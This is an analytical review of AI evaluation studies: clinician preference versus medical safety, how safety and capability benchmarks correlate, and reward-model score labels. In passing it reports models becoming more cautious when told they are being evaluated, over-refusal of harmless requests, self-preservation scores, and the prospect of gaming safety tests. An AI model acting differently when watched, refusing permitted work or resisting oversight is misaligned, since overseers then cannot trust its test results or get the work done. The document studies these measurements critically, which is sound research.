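*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a benchmark of consultations between primary-care doctors and specialists in which up to 24.6% of cases had advice that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a clinician who prefers the more complete answer may be choosing the safer one.

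Clarity is harder to classify because a clearly written dose is less likely to cause a mistake, but clear writing can also make a wrong dose more convincing. *MedArena* (2026), another study of clinicians' votes, found that clinicians often cited depth and clarity as reasons for their choices, and that bold text and lists influenced which model they preferred. It warns that voters could favour incorrect but persuasive answers.

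Length is the only feature in the group that a program can measure without a clinician's opinion. Winning answers were longer on average, but about 49.7% of long answers failed on harmlessness, compared with 22.6% of short ones. Clinicians could be rewarding length at the expense of safety, or difficult cases could be producing both longer answers and more mistakes. Elhassan and colleagues could separate these explanations by checking whether the longer of two answers to the same case tended to get the lower harmlessness score.

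A better analysis would put length and formatting in one group, completeness in another, and safety in a third. The share for surface features would probably be smaller if they included only length and formatting.

The two groups ranked in the same order in all six sets of votes with at least 100 comparisons. The surface share ranged from 54.1% in internal medicine to 66.4% in urology. Elhassan and colleagues take this as confirmation that expertise doesn't protect clinicians from a "fluency trap". But the analysis didn't include non-experts, so clinicians might still be much less susceptible than other people.

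### A correlation that doesn't match its table

Clinicians could usually choose the safer answer within a pair while the most popular models had high failure rates, because preference and safety can be correlated differently within pairs than across models. Elhassan and colleagues report that the model clinicians preferred most failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while the third most preferred failed in only 5.0%. A hospital that picked the most preferred model would have chosen one that failed over three times as often as the third.

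In one figure, the paper also reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness, which would mean that models clinicians liked more tended to be less safe. The paper's table of 12 models doesn't support this, because the correlation there between a model's preference rank and its harmlessness failure rate is only about 0.06. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible.

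The appendix doesn't explain the discrepancy. The table omits one of the study's models, but this can't account for the discrepancy, because adding that model would change the correlation between preference and safety only to about −0.2, even if it were both the most popular and the most harmful. The figure might use average harmlessness scores instead of failure rates, but that could explain the discrepancy only if the two measures ranked the models quite differently, with a correlation of no more than about 0.73.

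A sign error is another possibility. Leaving out GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.3 70B gives a correlation of the right size, 0.64, but it means that the preferred models failed less often. A graph of preference strength against failure rate would show this as −0.64, which a reader could easily mistake for a conflict between preference and safety. But there are 66 ways to leave out two of 12 models, so the match may be a coincidence.

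The paper may also combine results from different versions of the data. An earlier version of the study, *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, used 18,685 votes. The new paper's appendix still describes a dataset of about that size, with 18,748 case reviews. Two other results also suggest a mixture:

- When Elhassan and colleagues divide the answers by length, the harmlessness failure rate is at least 22% in both groups. But no model in the table of 12 has a rate above 18.0%. An overall rate can't be higher than every model's rate, unless the missing model was much worse than the rest and supplied many of the answers.
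- Models escalated 1.1% of short cases and 1.4% of long ones. When the division is by length of answer instead, the rates are 5.1% and 7.5%. The same answers can't have an overall rate in both ranges.

The text says that the negative association between preference and safety persists in short and long cases. The correlations in the accompanying table are for short and long answers, and only one of the four is negative:

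| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preference and accuracy | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Preference and harmlessness | 0.25 | −0.14 |

The table of 12 models supports the claim that preference rank was a poor guide to failure rates in this sample. The evidence doesn't establish the stronger claim that clinicians tend to prefer more harmful models.

### Harder cases for some models

Even that weaker claim may not reflect how safe the models are, because they didn't answer the same cases. Different specialties chose different models to test, and some specialties were much harder. These are the shares of answers that failed on harmlessness, and on either harmlessness or accuracy:

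| Specialty | Answers | Harmlessness | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms (ECGs) | 1,226 | 24.4% | 89.9% |
| Pathology | 1,360 | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| Reproductive health | 2,084 | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| General surgery | 41 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Only models that accept images, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, had to interpret the ECGs, which raises their overall failure rates compared with models that answered only written questions. If a model failed on harmlessness in 24.4% of ECGs and 5.0% of other cases, its overall rate would reach 18.0% only if about two thirds of its cases were ECGs. That share is large, so ECGs alone may not explain the gap between the first and third most preferred models, but a mixture of hard specialties might.

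Case mix affects failure rates more directly than preference ranks, because both models in a comparison answer the same case. For example, model A might interpret ECGs and fail 20% of the time against rivals that fail 30%. Model B might answer questions about hormones and fail 1% of the time against rivals that fail 0.5%. If clinicians voted only on safety, A could rank above B despite failing more often. Someone who saw only the rankings by preference and failure rate would wrongly conclude that clinicians had ignored safety.

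A fairer comparison would use the harmlessness ratings to pick the winner of each pair and fit a second Bradley–Terry model to those results. Case difficulty would then affect the safety and preference rankings in much the same way. If the two rankings still differed greatly, that would be good evidence that clinicians tend to prefer less safe models.

However, neither ranking would show whether a model is safe enough for a particular job. A model could win every ECG comparison and still give dangerous or inaccurate answers most of the time. Failure rates for each specialty are more useful for judging safety, but small samples make them imprecise. For example, zero failures in 41 surgical answers is compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%.

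### Reversing votes that conflict with safety

Elhassan and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted ranking. When a clinician's accuracy or harmlessness ratings contradict their vote, the comparison counts as a win for the other answer. The researchers then fit the Bradley–Terry model to the altered votes, which moves several cautious models up and some persuasive but less reliable ones down.

The method can noticeably change a model's score even though contradictions are rare. Suppose a model wins 60 of 100 votes against an equally varied set of rivals, and safety ratings contradict four of those wins. Flipping those four votes reduces the model's lead from 70 Elo points to 42, while discarding them reduces it to 58. Some neighbouring models in the original ranking have overlapping margins of error, so changes of this size could easily reorder them.

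Flipping a clinician's vote to the answer rated safer assumes that safety should outweigh everything else the clinician considered. This is convincing if the chosen answer scored −2 for harmlessness and the other scored +1, but much less so if the scores were +1 and +2. A score of +1 already means a generally good answer with minor issues, and the safer answer might have missed the diagnosis. A rule that flips votes only when the chosen answer is clearly dangerous would be easier to defend.

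It also assumes that when a clinician's vote and rating conflict, the rating is right. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) provides some support for this. Individual clinicians matched their colleagues' majority verdict 80.0% of the time on safety but 65.5% on overall preference. MOOVE's votes are also noisy. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared each clinician's choices with the consensus of the others and found an average kappa of only 0.32 when they included ties.

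But the ratings contain errors too. If two answers are equally safe and a clinician scores one a step too high or too low, the error has an even chance of contradicting the vote. Errors in a tenth of such pairs would produce contradictions in about 2% of all comparisons, half the observed rate for harmlessness. Elhassan and colleagues also found that clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about harmlessness, so flipping votes because of accuracy ratings is harder to justify.

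Finally, flipping treats a conflict as full evidence for the other answer. If nobody knows whether the vote or the rating was mistaken, it would be more cautious to count the comparison as a tie or leave it out.

The adjusted ranking will appear to favor safer models when judged by the same ratings that determined which votes to flip. A proper test would use ratings from one group of clinicians to adjust the ranking, then check whether the adjusted ranking predicts which models a different group considers safer on new cases.

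The choice of method also affects training. CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, used more than 12,500 evaluations from its own version of MOOVE to align and assess a medical language model. The hospital reports improvements on 11 qualities, including safety and clarity. If developers train on votes alone, the model may learn to sound complete without being safer. Training on flipped votes would penalise some dangerous answers, but the model would still learn to imitate the better of two dangerous ones. Developers could avoid this by excluding every answer that clinicians rated −1 or lower for harmlessness, then using preferences only to choose among the rest.

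## Correlations among safety and capability benchmarks

Clinicians can rate the harmlessness of an answer directly, but most developers measure safety with automatic benchmarks with names like "refusal" or "bias". Reporting these scores separately from preference ratings helps only if each benchmark measures the property it is named after. One way to check is to run many models on many benchmarks and see which scores rise and fall together.

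Desai and colleagues compared 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety, using 53 language models. They gave each benchmark one of 11 labels, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, based on what its developers said it measured. Under the logic of the multitrait-multimethod matrix, benchmarks with the same label should rank the models in a similar order and agree more with each other than with benchmarks that have different labels.

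Desai and colleagues analysed 48 benchmarks after dropping eight with unreliable rankings. On four of the eight, the best model barely outscored the median one, and on the other four, the format of the answers seemed to matter more than their content. In one of these, bAbI, models were told to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on those 52. Desai and colleagues found such problems by checking whether their ranking of models matched an older one, but only three models appeared in both, so they may have missed some.

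### Weak agreement under one label

Desai and colleagues used rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in the opposite order. They averaged these over all pairs of benchmarks with the same label. The average was 0.29 higher for capability labels than for safety labels. Correlations among benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection or bias were often near zero or negative.

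A weak correlation doesn't mean either benchmark is bad. For example, one of the two benchmarks labelled "privacy" asks models to rate how sensitive a piece of information is, and the other checks whether they reveal people's email addresses. A large model may understand privacy better and also have memorised more addresses, so it could do well on the first and badly on the second.

The second analysis was the comparison described earlier, which tests whether one ability per model predicts hidden answers on two benchmarks as well as a separate ability for each. It used the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. Desai and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. These are the average gains in AUC from using separate abilities:

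| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Over-refusal with over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark are as interchangeable as two benchmarks with the same capability label, so a developer who reports progress on both may be reporting one improvement twice.

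Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Models that refuse harmful requests more often tend to score worse on these benchmarks, with an average correlation of −0.42. No other pair of labels gained as much from separate abilities.

The 0.062 gain overstates how separate the two kinds of benchmark are, however, because a single ability can't describe scores that move in opposite directions unless one set is reversed. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour, but they don't report doing so for refusal. Some of the gain may therefore come from the two kinds of benchmark measuring the same trait, strictness, in opposite directions.

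Strictness probably isn't the whole explanation, because many models could still do well on both with a correlation of −0.42. The correlation was −0.51 among models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among later ones. The weaker correlation is consistent with developers getting better at avoiding the trade-off, although each group has fewer than 30 models. A developer who reports only refusals could improve the score by making a model refuse everything.

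### Concept or scoring format

To compare the influence of concept and format, Desai and colleagues took the benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal and fitted

$$\rho_{AB} = \beta_0 + \beta_c C_{AB} + \beta_f F_{AB}$$

Here $\rho_{AB}$ is the rank correlation between benchmarks $A$ and $B$. $C_{AB}$ indicates whether they share a concept, and $F_{AB}$ whether they share a format: multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference exactly, or free answers graded by an LLM judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When $F_{AB}$ distinguished only between benchmarks with and without an LLM judge, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

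The apparently strong method effect may partly reflect concept, because concept and format overlap heavily in the data. All but one of the refusal benchmarks use a judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. The one refusal benchmark without a judge, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal benchmarks. This is good evidence about that version of SG-Bench, but the 0.526 depends heavily on that one benchmark. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks also share the no-judge format, but they would agree closely anyway if both track general ability.

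Desai and colleagues got similar results when they regraded four benchmarks with a second judge, and none of their main statistics moved by more than 0.06. However, both judges are language models and may share the same habits. It would be more informative to ask each harmful question and each reasoning question in several formats.

Bias benchmarks come closer to such a design because several of them report separate scores for race and gender. If they measured racial bias and gender bias as distinct qualities, gender scores from two different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than race and gender scores from the same benchmark. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher for race and gender scores from the same benchmark. Some of this gap was predictable because those scores often use the same question templates, but it is still very large. A developer who improves a "gender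 bias" score has mostly shown progress on that particular test.

### BBQ accuracy as a test of reasoning

BBQ is a popular bias benchmark. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at reasoning.

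Desai and colleagues tested BBQ's label by calculating

$$T = \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{proposed}} - \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{current}}$$

The first term is the benchmark's average correlation with benchmarks under the proposed label, ignoring signs, and the second is the same average for its current label. For BBQ's accuracy score, changing the label from bias to reasoning gave 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23. They also tried the method on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. It kept its label, as they expected, with values between −0.62 and −0.52 for three capability labels.

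The test is weaker when the benchmarks under the current label agree poorly with one another. Bias benchmarks do, so almost any of them that depends on general ability might fit better under reasoning. The 0.15 shows that BBQ accuracy is a doubtful measure of bias, but not that the other bias benchmarks are better.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) reached the same conclusion about BBQ by a different method. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, fitted an item response model with several abilities to results from 100 open models on 16 benchmarks, without telling it what each benchmark was for. Two main abilities emerged, which Ai2 called general reasoning and safety. These are some of the benchmarks' correlations with them:

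| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest (refusal and over-refusal) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (bias) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | −0.21 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.72 | 0.34 |

In the safety column here, a positive number means that higher scores are associated with more safety. Ai2 prints this column with the opposite signs, because the direction of a latent factor is arbitrary.

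WMDP counts a lack of dangerous knowledge as safe, so weak models look safest. It also gives the same credit to a model that doesn't know an answer as to one that knows but refuses. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions.

IFEval measures a form of instruction fidelity, and here its scores mostly rose with reasoning. Hardy and colleagues found a part of IFEval that was unrelated to model size, but they had first separated out general ability, so the two results are compatible. A better IFEval score can come from a more capable model or from training aimed at following instructions, and the total doesn't show which.

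BBQ's label matters because developers rely on the benchmark. OpenAI used BBQ accuracy for GPT-5 and Anthropic used it for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and neither used any of the other bias benchmarks for these models. BBQ also produces a separate bias score, which developers report less often.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether safety scores partly measure capability. It standardised scores on 12 capability benchmarks and combined them into one capability score per model, using the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that varies most across models. This component captured 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models. The paper then calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and various safety benchmarks.

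Among the preference benchmarks, general capability correlated 0.79 with MT-Bench, where an LLM judge grades the answers, and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena ratings. The correlations with training compute were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.62. The capability benchmarks correlated 0.68 with one another on average, so for the models of that time, an arena rating was nearly as closely tied to general capability as one capability test was to another.

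With 26 models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.62 is roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The models also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open ones, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Today's leading models differ much less, so among them the arena may reflect capability less and other qualities more.

Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A more capable model may be safer in some ways, for instance because it gives fewer wrong medical answers, and its developer could truthfully say that it is safer on a test of those answers. But the score would not show that the developer's safety work had achieved anything, because a bigger model might have improved just as much without it.

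Some safety scores do not rise with capability. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, note that *Safetywashing* found a negative correlation with capability for MACHIAVELLI, which tests for unethical behaviour in text-based games. The later results from Desai and colleagues are also milder than the term "safetywashing" suggests, since benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated only 0.04 more on average with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark.

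Desai and colleagues didn't remove general ability before comparing benchmarks, and they list this as a limitation. Two safety tests could agree only because strong models do better on both. Suppose that they correlate 0.60 with each other and that each correlates 0.62 with capability. With capability held constant, the correlation between them is

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.62^2}{1-0.62^2} \approx 0.35$$

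Their other main caveat, that safety may be a composite, points the other way, since the parts of a composite needn't correlate.

### Model size as a source of correlation

Model size is one reason scores rise together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve for each task that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters. The average correlation between what the curves left unexplained was 0.48.

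Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement, but most of it remains. Controlling for size also reduced the largest component of the correlations only from about 62% of the total to 49%. Parameter count is a crude measure, though, since models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data. Size explained 52% of the variation in a task about humorous misspellings of names, but only 12% in a logic task about who is lying.

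Kearns argues that the general ability found with ordinary factor models is actually size, and proposes a model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn produce the scores, with some error at each step. The evidence that this model fits better is mixed. It did better on two measures that reward simplicity, but slightly worse on two common measures of fit (CFI 0.978 versus 0.984, RMSEA 0.068 versus 0.062).

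All 19 tasks test capability, so this analysis doesn't show how much size affects safety scores. A similar analysis of safety benchmarks would be useful, especially if it also included the amount of safety training, which companies rarely publish.

### Three safety factors or one

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether a single alignment score makes sense. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, described earlier, drew on up to 192 models and found three factors in eight safety benchmarks. Its researchers call the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Petrova and Burden tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios and found one general factor, so they conclude that alignment behaves as "a unified construct".

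Petrova and Burden put models under pressure over several turns. In one scenario, a user with a bad business plan claims to have startup experience, and the model has to stick to its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5. The researchers then averaged the scores for each of 37 behaviours, such as sycophancy and privacy protection. Across models, the average correlation between behaviours was 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variation and the second only 7.8%.

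They also cite an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.978, but this is weak evidence for a single factor. With $k$ standardised scores and an average correlation of $\bar r$,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

With 37 scores, an average correlation of only 0.20 would still give an alpha of 0.90.

The two studies' results differ less than they first appear to. In the three-factor study, a single factor explained 47% of the variation, and refusal strictness correlated with contextual harm at 0.65. Its researchers are confident only that there are at least two factors. The remaining difference could come from the tests, the judges or the models.

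OR-Bench-Hard, one of the eight benchmarks, rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusals, were between −0.77 and −0.67. None of Petrova and Burden's six categories is devoted to over-refusal. If nearly every test rewards caution, a cautious model will do well on most of them, so a single factor is likely to appear.

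A single judge can also make separate behaviours look related. Suppose that the true behaviours correlate 0.30 across models, and that the judge likes some models' manner more than others', which adds the same bonus to all of a model's scores. If the bonus has a variance of $v$, relative to 1 for each behaviour, the observed correlation is

$$\frac{0.30+v}{1+v}$$

To reach 0.54, $v$ must be about 0.52. That would be a very large halo effect, and the judge's scores correlated 0.84 with people's average scores on 50 scenarios, so the judge probably isn't the whole explanation. But when people and the judge listed what a model had done wrong, their lists hardly matched (an F1 of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement), so both may have been responding to a similar overall impression.

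The three-factor study has the opposite problem, because it used each benchmark's own scoring method. Its factors match those methods remarkably well:

| Benchmark | Described as a test of | Scored by | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harm | LLM judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harm | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harm | LLM judge | Refusal strictness |
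| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | LLM judge | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harm | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harm | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |

AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer have stated purposes similar to HarmBench's, but each grouped with a benchmark that has a different purpose. There are 210 ways to divide eight benchmarks into groups of four, two and two, and only one keeps the four benchmarks scored by language models together and the two scored by phrase matching together. Such patterns are easy to find after seeing the results, and similar content explains some of the grouping. Still, the second and third factors may partly reflect how the benchmarks score answers. Regrading all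 the stored answers with one judge would test this without new answers from the models.

The choice of models also matters. Petrova and Burden's 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI averaged 4.05, and the 12 from other developers averaged 3.41. In the published scores, this split accounts for nearly half of the variation in overall results. Companies that spend a lot on safety training probably work on honesty, privacy and manipulation at once, which would produce a general factor even if the behaviours had nothing else in common. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility. If it is right, training a model to be honest might not improve how it handles privacy.

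Capability is another shared cause. The general factor correlated 0.72 with a capability index across 19 models, so the two share about half of their variation. If capability affected the behaviours only through the general factor, removing capability's effect would leave a factor that still explained about 42% of the remaining variation. The general factor therefore probably reflects more than capability, although with 19 models the correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

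A sample of 24 models is also too small to reveal minor factors. In random data of the same size, the largest component can account for about 14% of the variation. The third factor in the other study added only 8 percentage points, so Petrova and Burden would probably have missed one that small.

They single out self-preservation as the exception to their general factor, but its correlation with the factor was only −0.11, which could easily be chance. They explain the negative correlation by saying that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. However, a high score in their rubric means good behaviour, so unless they reversed the scale for self-preservation, a negative correlation would suggest that better-aligned models did slightly worse on it.

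### When a single score is defensible

A single score can reasonably summarise how models did on a published list of tests. A reader could use Petrova and Burden's average with some confidence to guess which of two models would do better on a similar list, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular behaviour. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the top model, scored 4.88 for safety but 4.03 for robustness to attacks. Mistral Large 3 scored 3.84 for accepting oversight and 2.39 for avoiding manipulation. Scores for privacy protection ranged from 1.22 to 5.00.

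A combined score is harder to estimate when its component benchmarks conflict. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate 0.89 with each other, but both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, so the average correlation among the three is −0.18. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raises this average to 0.78 and makes the combined score much easier to estimate from a few questions. But the new combined score measures strictness and rises when a model refuses harmless requests, so it is less useful than the original to anyone who wants a model that is both safe and helpful. Reporting refusal and over-refusal separately avoids the problem.

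Correlations also can't show whether models behave the same way outside the test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested models with a prompt saying that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Their estimated refusal ability typically rose by 1.69 units, enough to raise the chance of refusing a typical request from 50% to about 84%. If every model became more cautious by the same amount during tests, all the scores would be too high, but the correlations and factors would stay the same.

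### Different behaviours inside HarmBench

Even a single benchmark can combine several behaviours. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines HELM Safety, which averages five datasets into one score. Four of them seem to test whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of those four, models passed 92% to 94% of the questions on average, so these datasets barely distinguish between models. Only HarmBench, with a 67% pass rate, had results that varied enough to study question by question.

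Stewart and colleagues dropped two questions from HarmBench, leaving 199 direct harmful requests, 99 with a longer context and 100 for copyrighted text. They used the results of 81 AI models to predict hidden answers. A standard statistical model with one refusal ability gave the actual results a geometric mean probability of about 63%. A statistical model with a separate ability for each kind of request reached 77%.

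That comparison exaggerates the benefit of separate abilities. Keeping a single ability but letting even the weakest models pass some questions raised the figure to 72%. The improvement from 72% to 77% is the fairer estimate, and it still supports more than one ability. The same two LLM judges graded every question, so a difference in judges can't explain the improvement.

Two models can have the same total score on HarmBench but differ in an important way. A model that refuses every harmful request but always reproduces copyrighted text passes 75% of the benchmark. So does a model that never reproduces copyrighted text and refuses every harmful request that comes with context, but complies with half of the direct ones. Most people would consider the second model much more dangerous.

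Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models that had the same overall refusal ability. On a few questions, one company's models still passed more often than the other's. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched models on the relevant kind of request instead, so they probably came from averaging different behaviours. The comparison included only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, so some real differences between the companies could remain.

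Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright questions correlated much less with safety than its other questions did. This agreement is reassuring because the two studies used different sets of models. A small model may pass the copyright questions because it can't remember the lyrics, which might explain the lower correlation. In WildJailbreak, another safety benchmark, Ai2 found that harmful prompts tracked safety while harmless ones tracked reasoning. Only 250 of the 2,250 prompts are harmless, so the total score mostly hides over-refusal.

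Ai2's method correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a simpler method based on each model's average on the benchmark. However, all the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and a different set of benchmarks might produce different abilities. Ai2 also warns that a developer could use the method to remove the most revealing safety questions, leaving a test that an unsafe model would pass.

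### ArmoRM's 19 labelled scores

Separate labels can be misleading inside a reward model too. ArmoRM scores a chatbot's answer on 19 qualities, then combines the scores into one. This should make it easier to see why it rates one answer above another, if each score measures the quality it is named after.

An informal audit checked how often each score was higher for the answer that people preferred. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a collection of ordinary preference votes about helpfulness and harmlessness, only one of the 19 scores passed the audit's threshold of 65%. On RewardBench, where each pair tests a particular skill, 17 did. Some labels in the audit, such as engagement, don't appear in ArmoRM's own list of scores, so these counts may be unreliable. The labels that do match include the five qualities that people rated separately in a dataset called HelpSteer2. For these, the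 audit could select pairs of answers that differed mainly in one quality:

| Score | Ordinary votes | Pairs that differ mainly in this quality |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |

The low figures for ordinary votes don't show that the labels are wrong. If people preferred shorter answers in 61% of pairs, a perfect measure of verbosity would match their choices only 39% of the time. Using overall preference to validate a score for one quality repeats the mistake of reading a leaderboard as a measure of fidelity. The selected pairs are a better test, and by that standard the verbosity score works very well. (The complexity figure comes from only 35 pairs.)

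The results for helpfulness are less convincing. In the 200 pairs chosen to differ mainly in helpfulness, the more helpful answer had the higher safety score 71% of the time, the higher instruction-following score also 71% of the time, and the higher helpfulness score 67% of the time. The difference could be due to chance. But if a safety score detects helpfulness as well as a helpfulness score does, a developer can't treat a higher safety score as evidence of safety. The developer would need to test the score on pairs of equally helpful answers, only one of which is harmful, to find out whether it also measures safety.
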